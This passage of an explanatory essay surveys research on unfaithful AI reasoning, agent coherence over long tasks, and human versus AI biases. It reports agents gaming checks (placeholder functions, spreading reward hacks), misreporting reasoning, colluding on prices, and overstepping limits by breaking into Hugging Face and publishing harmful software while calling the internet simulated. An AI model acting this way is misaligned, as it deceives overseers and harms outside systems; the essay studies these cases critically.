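They conclude that the text after the boundary has little to no influence, even when the model appears to be checking its work. That seems too strong, since altering half of the later numbers in their experiment changed 28% of the answers. A check that finds no mistake should also leave the answer unchanged. Still, the earlier steps clearly matter more. The experiment covered only problems where reasoning had made the model much more confident, so it doesn't show how often models write out reasoning for problems they could have answered at once.

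### Planning that nobody reads

Some of a model's work never appears in its text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers added meaningless filler where reasoning would normally go. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The filler contained no reasoning, so the model must have used the extra room for calculations it did not write down.

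Such hidden work is easier to see in poetry. Researchers who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had prepared a rhyme in advance also tested whether the preparation affected what it wrote. In one poem, the model had "rabbit" and "habit" ready as rhymes for "grab it" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a word of their own at the same point, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. These results are better evidence of a plan than a decoded signal alone, which was most of the evidence for the agent in the grid world.

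*What's the plan?* (2026) found similar planning mechanisms in other language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Researchers used it to see that Claude Opus 4.6 was also planning to end a line with "rabbit". However, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that although models often choose a rhyme early, even large ones seldom plan far ahead without help. That study looked only at planning inside the network, but an agent can also write down a plan and follow it for hours.

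The same work on Claude 3.5 Haiku compared explanations with internal activity in two calculations. In one, the model was asked for 36 + 59 and answered 95. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was false, although the model had calculated the correct answer by other steps.

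In the other case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate on its own, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and its internal activity showed that it had found this number by dividing 4 by 5. It had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a calculation. Someone reading only the two explanations would have had trouble telling which one to distrust.

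### People miss their own reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a study that resembles the hint test. *Stranger than Fiction* describes how they asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right, but none of their explanations mentioned its position. Philosophers and psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely answering a question without access to the true answer.

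In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

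This effect is called choice blindness, and researchers have since produced it with tastes, smells and political attitudes. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the reasons people gave for swapped choices did not differ significantly from their reasons for genuine ones in features such as certainty and emotion.

Both experiments were designed to catch people out, and people explain their choices better when the causes are less strange. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* asked participants how much weight they had given to each feature of the options they chose between. The average correlation between their reports and the weights that best explained their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between a third and a half also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to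 three times as many as expected by chance. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought people often know what they feel and plan even when they are wrong about why.

No study here put people and models through the same test, so the numbers don't show which of them explains itself better.

### From bad explanations to bad reasoning

A system can reason and still give an unfaithful explanation of its reasoning. Claude did calculate 36 + 59, but not by the textbook method it described. Someone who defends a photograph they didn't choose may also have had good reasons for preferring the other one. Conversely, a system with no purposes can give a completely faithful explanation. A risk formula, for example, could print its reasons after every calculation, such as "risk 12%, threshold 10%, biopsy recommended".

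Unfaithful explanations do more damage to trust than no explanation. Suppose a hospital's AI agent advises against surgery for a patient and cites her high blood pressure, but was actually influenced by a note that she had complained about a nurse. A doctor who checks the explanation will find that her blood pressure is high and may approve the decision, whereas without an explanation the doctor might have read the whole file.

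An explanation can still be useful as an argument, whatever caused the agent to write it. The doctor can ask whether high blood pressure is a good enough reason to refuse this operation, just as an appeal court can examine a judge's written reasons. Written reasoning may also help people predict what an agent will do next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning reflects its later behaviour well, which could be true even if the reasoning omits some of the causes of that behaviour.

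To find out whether the complaint affected the advice, the hospital can adapt the hint test by running the agent several times with the note and several times without it, then comparing the recommendations. This works even if the agent's explanation is unfaithful, but only for causes that someone at the hospital has thought to test.

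## What happens when AI agents act alone for a long time?

A hospital can run an agent several times on the same case to learn how the agent's mistakes vary. An agent that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing a goal its user didn't want, while one that makes a different mistake each time is probably confused. The difference matters most on long tasks, where an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks the result.

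### Steady mistakes and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of mistake with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the target and the system's average result. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

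error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a café needs 100 cartons of milk a week and tries out three ordering agents:

| Agent | Weekly order | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Erratic | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Mixed | 102 or 114, equally often | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |

The steady agent behaves as if its target were 110, while the erratic agent's orders are wrong every week but average out to the right amount. If the café ran the mixed agent four times and averaged the orders, its variance would fall from 36 to 9 and its error from 100 to 73. Averaging would not help the steady agent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from one model, its variance fell in the same way and its bias did not change. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't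 average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would respond to situations such as being disconnected. On all the tasks, the models produced less consistent results as they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

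Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split a model's attempts at each science question and each software repair into shorter and longer halves. The two halves were about equally successful, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Even so, length may be more a symptom of inconsistency than a cause, since a model may write more once its reasoning has gone wrong. When the researchers allowed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4.

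Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as erratic, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

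Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. There are several reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

Error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not how much harm the errors do. Suppose an agent that tidies folders deletes an important file in 80% of runs. If a deletion counts as 1 and the target is 0, the error is 0.8, bias² is 0.64 and variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 20%. If engineers cut the deletions to 30% of runs, bias² falls to 0.09, variance rises to 0.21, and error-incoherence rises to 70%. The agent is now much safer but scores as much less coherent, so the score is a poor guide to danger. This effect can't explain the difference between short and long attempts, because they were about equally successful.

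The measure also compares separate runs, so an agent that pursued one wrong goal all Monday and a different one all Tuesday would look erratic, even though it was consistent within each day.

The models date from 2025, and the tasks were short by current standards. Hägele and colleagues also believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things for these tasks. When training rewards the wrong things, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. So we can't infer from their results what a newer agent would do over several days, especially if its training rewarded it for getting a good score by any means.

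### Rewriting half a million lines

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript software. In May 2026 he used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. His estimate may be optimistic, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such a rewrite, estimated at nine months, can take more than two years because programmers keep adding features to the old version.

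Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. But Willison (2026) provides outside evidence that the result works. He found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which suggests that the new version was already running on a very large number of computers.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.

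At first none of the new code worked, and at one stage the agents faced about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling into a program a computer can run. They fixed these and moved on to Bun's tests, which include more than a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on the eleventh day every test passed on all six types of computer. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. It introduced 19 known faults, all of which Sumner's team has fixed.

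The agents also made some strange choices. Within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, several were issuing commands that hid or threw away one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders, which followed the instruction literally but defeated its purpose. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and a few hours later the workarounds had stopped.

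This is strong evidence that AI agents can keep making progress towards a distant goal, but weaker evidence that any one of them could do so alone. Sumner broke the work into small jobs, read the agents' output on most days, and changed their instructions when something went wrong. The tests caught mistakes before they could build up, a kind of correction that Hägele and colleagues say long tasks usually lack.

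### Running a shop

A business has no set of tests to show whether yesterday's decisions were right. In mid-2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in a San Francisco office, according to IntuitionLabs. In a related trial, two agents ran a vending kiosk at a newspaper, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000 and ruined the business with purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, so their failure did not come from pursuing profit too hard.

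Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year. The agent sets prices, orders stock, and deals with dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has left at the end, and Epoch AI reports each model's average over five runs. In 2025, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, far more than any model made at the time. Models were, however, getting better at staying coherent for the whole year.

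In a newer version, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. We can't compare that directly with the $63,000 because the models were competing for the same customers. The models began coordinating their prices once they learned they were on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

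An agent that breaks a price agreement to win more customers is pursuing profit with little regard for anything else, rather than acting out of confusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes another model, Claude Fable 5, as finding ways to justify its own misconduct, and Anthropic reports that the model took part in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. Whoever wrote the instructions for an earlier round bears some of the blame, because they told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. But a human manager with the same instructions would still be expected to know that price-fixing is usually illegal.

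Real shops remain a harder test. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, reports that an Andon Labs agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event it held for publicity. The sales figure alone doesn't show whether Mona made a profit.

### Days of work on a false belief

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

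Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without doing it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers. METR believes OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have just handed in the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

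The agents' work was purposeful. Some agents assigned jobs to others and kept track of who was doing what. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own tasks, because the results might help the group. Nobody had given them these intermediate goals, and most of the work was aimed at getting a passing score.

The agents' judgement was terrible. They relied on a false belief, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the break-in was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the break-in began still took part. They wrote that it would help the shared effort, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

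That 90% is not a fair estimate of how other agents would behave. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the agents also ran on an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, produced roughly 5% of the activity. METR also had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

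### Explaining away the evidence

The agents in the OpenAI test were wrong about how someone would score them. In four incidents at Anthropic, models were wrong about something more basic, whether the systems they were attacking were real, or at least wrote as if they were wrong. Their exercises involved breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had given them access, and they broke into real systems. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

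The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which took 1,881 actions. It spent much of that time trying to publish harmful software in a public library that programmers download from. It succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the software. Throughout, it described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of how this happened. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the original model had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the run. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the copies had to answer the question and the original didn't. But the original didn't address whether the results were real in only 27% of cases, and in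 72% it described them as part of the simulation.

Given the instructions, some initial confidence that the internet was simulated was reasonable. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 that it was fake, and each surprising detail was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent details would multiply the odds that it was real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, bringing them to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The details were not independent, because a good enough simulation would reproduce them all, so the correct probability would be lower, but it should still have risen as the evidence came in.

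Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Researchers paused the record at different points and asked it about this possibility. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility up to about 88% of the time. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

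The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped trying to carry out the plan on the real system only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

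A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch worked well at first and then wore off:

| Steps the model had taken since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity influences it more than the instruction does. The replays began partway through a harmful run, so they may overstate how harmfully the model would behave from a fresh start. Other AI models classified most of the results.

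The other incidents involved different errors. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and stopped once it realised its mistake. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model usually carried on attacking. An agent can therefore pursue a goal steadily within each run, yet the outcomes can differ greatly between runs.

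In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

### Cheating that spreads

When agents can read one another's work, a bad decision by one can change what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

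Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited code written to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore fail the test or report the fault. Some agents could also see a record of what their teammates had submitted. These results, from several of the experiments, are all for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

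| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Record showed only honest work | 4% |
| Record showed a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record showed a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

One explanation is that agents treat "accepted" as permission. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. That rate is still high, which supports a second explanation, that agents learn from the cheat how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Both explanations are probably true. A warning from an honest teammate also worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when it marked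 the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The habit of cheating didn't always last. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared. And when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

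Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. A case at Google DeepMind suggests that the same thing can happen without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker, and other agents then received them from the library as accepted work. According to tbreak, this cleared the 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents warned others, checked the false proofs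 or complained, but they could not remove the proofs.

### Two different charges

Critics often say that AI agents lack purpose and have poor judgement. These are different criticisms, and evidence against one can support the other. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have done much less damage if they had drifted from one aim to another. The newspaper's AI shopkeeper, by contrast, would have done better if it had been more committed to making money.

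The incidents are consistent with the claim that AI has no purposes of its own. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, and Jaeger could say that people supplied the goal in every case. But that claim gives no reason to expect an agent to give up. The agents worked for hours or days, changed methods when one failed, and set themselves goals that nobody had listed. For people affected by the results, this behavior is most of what matters about having a purpose.

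These agents lacked something closer to the accountant's ability to notice that meeting a deadline would mean breaking the law, and to object. Opus 5.5 did show this ability when it gave up a passing score and reported the fault. An agent can have a lot of persistence and little judgement, or the reverse, but the two can still affect each other. Mythos 5 became less likely to obey a reminder with every step it took, so its persistence may have been weakening its judgement.

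The two faults need different remedies. An agent that loses track of its goal needs small jobs, frequent tests and reviewers, which is roughly what Sumner provided. The same help could make an agent with bad judgement better at doing the wrong thing, so that agent needs limits that don't depend on its own reading of the situation. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, as the instructions claimed they were.

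## Are people more rational than AI systems?

When AI agents are reported to misbehave, defenders of AI often point out that people also cling to bad plans and explain away evidence. Psychologists have measured such failings in people since the 1970s, and researchers now give AI systems many of the same tests. On some of these tests, the best models are more consistent than people, while other models do much worse.

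### Framing, anchoring and noise

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 lives on average. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

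Either programme is a reasonable choice, but the difference between the groups is a problem. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

In anchoring, a number pulls a later estimate toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Birte Englich and others in which legal professionals rolled two dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The average sentence was 5.28 months when the dice totaled 3 and 7.81 months when they totaled 9.

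These biases push most people in the same direction. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein studied unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They measured it with a noise audit, in which professionals judge the same cases separately. At an insurance company, they compared pairs of employees and divided the difference between their figures by the average. If one underwriter prices a policy at £800 and another at £1,400, the £600 difference is 55% of the £1,100 average.

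That was the typical difference between underwriters. Between the employees who assess claims it was 43%, and the company's managers had expected about 10%. An audit can reveal errors even if nobody knows the right price, because if two underwriters are £600 apart, at least one is wrong by £300 or more. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, draws on this audit in a mathematical model of group decisions.

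### Are these really mistakes?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many of these supposed errors are sensible in real settings. People usually choose their words for a reason, so a change of wording carries information. Suppose a man pours half the water from a full glass into an empty one, then asks for the half-empty glass. Most people will hand him the glass that started full. "Half-empty" and "half-full" are logically equivalent, but his choice of "half-empty" suggests that he means that glass.

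The disease problem may work in a similar way. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Gigerenzer cites experiments in which the framing effect disappeared when researchers added that 400 people would not be saved. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found in 2016 that the effect persisted despite this kind of clarification.

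Gigerenzer calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it works well in the setting where people use it. For example, an investor who splits her money equally between all the available funds ignores their past returns. Yet when Victor DeMiguel and his colleagues compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods in 2009, none did consistently better. The equal split may have a large bias, but it has no variance because chance patterns in old data don't affect it.

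This defence works better for some errors than others. A number that a colleague mentions is often relevant, so a habit of leaning towards such numbers may help people. But a judge who has just rolled dice knows that the total has nothing to do with the theft.

Framing and anchoring have both held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports that Anton Kühberger pooled many framing studies in 1998 and found a reliable effect whose size depends on the design of the task. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated both tests with more than 6,000 people. Anchoring was at least as strong as in the original work, and framing was roughly half as strong. Some related research replicated poorly, especially on priming, the idea that a passing cue such as a picture of a flag changes people's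 behaviour. Kahneman later admitted that he had trusted small priming studies too much.

### The same tests on machines

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic problems to GPT-3, an early language model, and reported in 2023 that it showed the framing effect. That result is now dated, and later models differ widely.

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models that answered without reasoning first. In each scenario, such as an outbreak or a storm, a model chose between keeping a third of what was at risk with certainty and gambling on keeping everything. The researchers wrote each scenario in terms of gains and in terms of losses, then subtracted the share of safe choices under the loss wording from the share under the gain wording. In some runs, the model could first open a few cards with information about the options, such as their cost and worst case.

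| Model | Gap with no cards (percentage points) | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Extra information usually narrowed the gap, but most of the cards counted against the gamble. So some models may have switched to the safe option because of the information on the cards, without becoming any less sensitive to the wording.

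A group of 198 students also answered the scenarios. They had a gap of 19 points when they opened at most one card and no clear gap when they opened more. This looks better than any of the models' results without cards, but the tests were not the same. The students always saw the gain scenarios first and never saw the same topic in both wordings, so the topics or tiredness could have widened or narrowed their gap.

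Reasoning models do much better on some tests of this kind. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100, and compared their choices with the ones that had the highest average payoff. The correlation was at least 0.86 for three leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, and 0.14 for people. Switching between gains and losses barely affected the reasoning models, and it affected people much less than it affected conversational models.

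The 0.14 makes people look less rational than they are. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, which resembled problems that people are known to get wrong. Someone who takes a certain $65 over a 70% chance of $100 gives up $5 on average, but that choice can be reasonable if she needs the money for rent. The measure of wording effects, however, overstates people's consistency, because the researchers treated all 360 as one group. If 30 people in every 100 switch from the safe option to the gamble when the wording changes, and another 30 switch the other way, the group looks perfectly consistent.

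People also came closer to the highest-payoff choices when they saw a list of a gamble's past results instead of its stated odds, which fits Gigerenzer's view that people handle experience better than abstract probabilities. The leading models all moved further from those choices, and the conversational ones moved much further.

Reasoning does not remove every bias, however. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions that covered six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature that triggers the bias in people. The score was:

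bias = (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / length of the scale

In Kraishan's scoring, a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. For example, if the bias predicts a higher answer and a model's average rises from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. Anchoring averaged 0.16 and shifted answers in the human direction in all seven models. For framing, all seven shifted in the opposite direction, with an average score of −0.34. A model that shifts in the opposite direction is no more coherent than a person, because irrelevant wording still changes its answer.

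Loss aversion, confirmation bias and persistence with a failing project were also reversed in every model. But Kraishan tested each bias with only five decisions, too few to establish those three reversals. The reasoning models were no less biased than the models they were paired with. Reasoning for longer did not make Claude Haiku 4.5 less biased either, though its reasoning never exceeded a few hundred words.

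Chandramouli and Gernand found that models that don't reason first show framing effects in the same direction as people, but Kraishan found the reverse in similar models. The choice of problems probably explains much of this conflict. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. The loss wording raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points on a version of the disease problem, but lowered it by 11 points on a rewritten problem. A framing score from a handful of problems may therefore depend as much on the problems as on the model.

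Gigerenzer's defence of people can also apply to machines. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to choose A or B in a vote where anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless enough others also choose B. When the prompt stated that A was safe, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it stated that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they chose B in 68.8%. Part of this increase could be a reasonable response to differences between the prompts, which Wang and Zhang treat as logically equivalent. The second prompt does not state outright that A is safe, and a reader might expect it to persuade other voters to choose B, which would make B less dangerous.

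### Problems the models have read about

The disease problem appears in many textbooks, usually with an explanation of what people get wrong. A language model's training data almost certainly includes it, so a good answer might come from memorization.

Imperatrice and colleagues found a sign of this with another classic problem. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that when a description of a woman fits an activist, many people rank her as more likely to be a bank teller and an activist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every activist bank teller is a bank teller. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 attempts but got an edited version with the same logic wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

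The researchers then wrote 30 more versions. Jev always got 11 of them right and always got nine wrong, and overall it was wrong 54% of the time. Anyone who had tested it only on the original would have thought it understood the rule. However, this doesn't prove that Jev had memorised the original, and Jev is one specialised model.

Familiarity with a well-known test may also cause a model to show a bias, not just hide one. When GPT-4.1 could read cards, it chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every Chandramouli and Gernand scenario except the outbreak in which 400 people would die, where it did so 73% of the time. That scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's, so the model may have been reproducing the answer that people famously give. It may also just have reacted to the mention of deaths. The researchers did not test which explanation was correct.

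### Asking the same question twice

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. A researcher can easily check such a judge for noise by asking it the same question again, because the first answer doesn't affect the second.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. The average was 2.9% for the 14 steadiest questions and 23.6% for the other 15. Turning off most of the deliberate randomness in the models' output cut the overall figure to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

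Yagubyan compares the resulting 86% consistency of a model with itself to an earlier finding that different people agreed with each other 81% of the time when they judged pairs of answers. The two models preferred the same answer 76% of the time, which is a fairer match for agreement between people.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave both models and people pairs of answers in both orders. They counted how often the verdict changed with the order:

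| Judge | Answers of varied quality | Answers of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| 20 graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

When the answers were of similar quality, the students were more consistent than ten of the 13 models. The students were probably more consistent than the table suggests, because a different student judged each order of the answers, so their figures include ordinary disagreement between two people. Feng and colleagues compared each model only with itself.

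Newer models also tend to be steadier when they judge text with slang and other surface flaws. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that each kind of flaw tested changed only about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, while the least steady AI judges changed theirs roughly ten times as often.

If the insurance company replaced its underwriters with one consistent model, most of the 55% variation in their prices would disappear. The prices might still be wrong, and a noise audit can't detect a mistake that every underwriter makes.

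### "Humans are unreliable too"

People who defend AI often appeal to findings like these. Their reply works well against one particular argument:

1. A rational agent never contradicts itself or lets irrelevant wording change its choices.
2. AI systems do both.
3. So AI systems are not rational agents.

People also do both, and nearly everyone counts them as rational agents. If that view is right, the first premise is false and the argument fails.

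The conclusion could still be true for some other reason. A critic might say that a rational agent needs a minimum level of consistency. Llama 4 Maverick, with its 79-point gap, might fall short of a standard that GPT-5.1 meets. Or the critic might say that rational agents correct a contradiction once they see it. People can do this, but so can some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave far more coherent probabilities when it could see its earlier answers.

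Evidence that people make irrational decisions is not a reason to rely on an AI system. For example, a hospital may know that its doctors miss 10% of tumours without knowing how many a model would miss.

Two equally unreliable judges may fail on different cases. If a doctor and a model each miss 10% of tumours, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same tumour only 1% of the time. A hospital that uses both could catch 99% of tumours, but would also have more false alarms. If the doctor and the model miss the same tumours, using both catches no more than using one.

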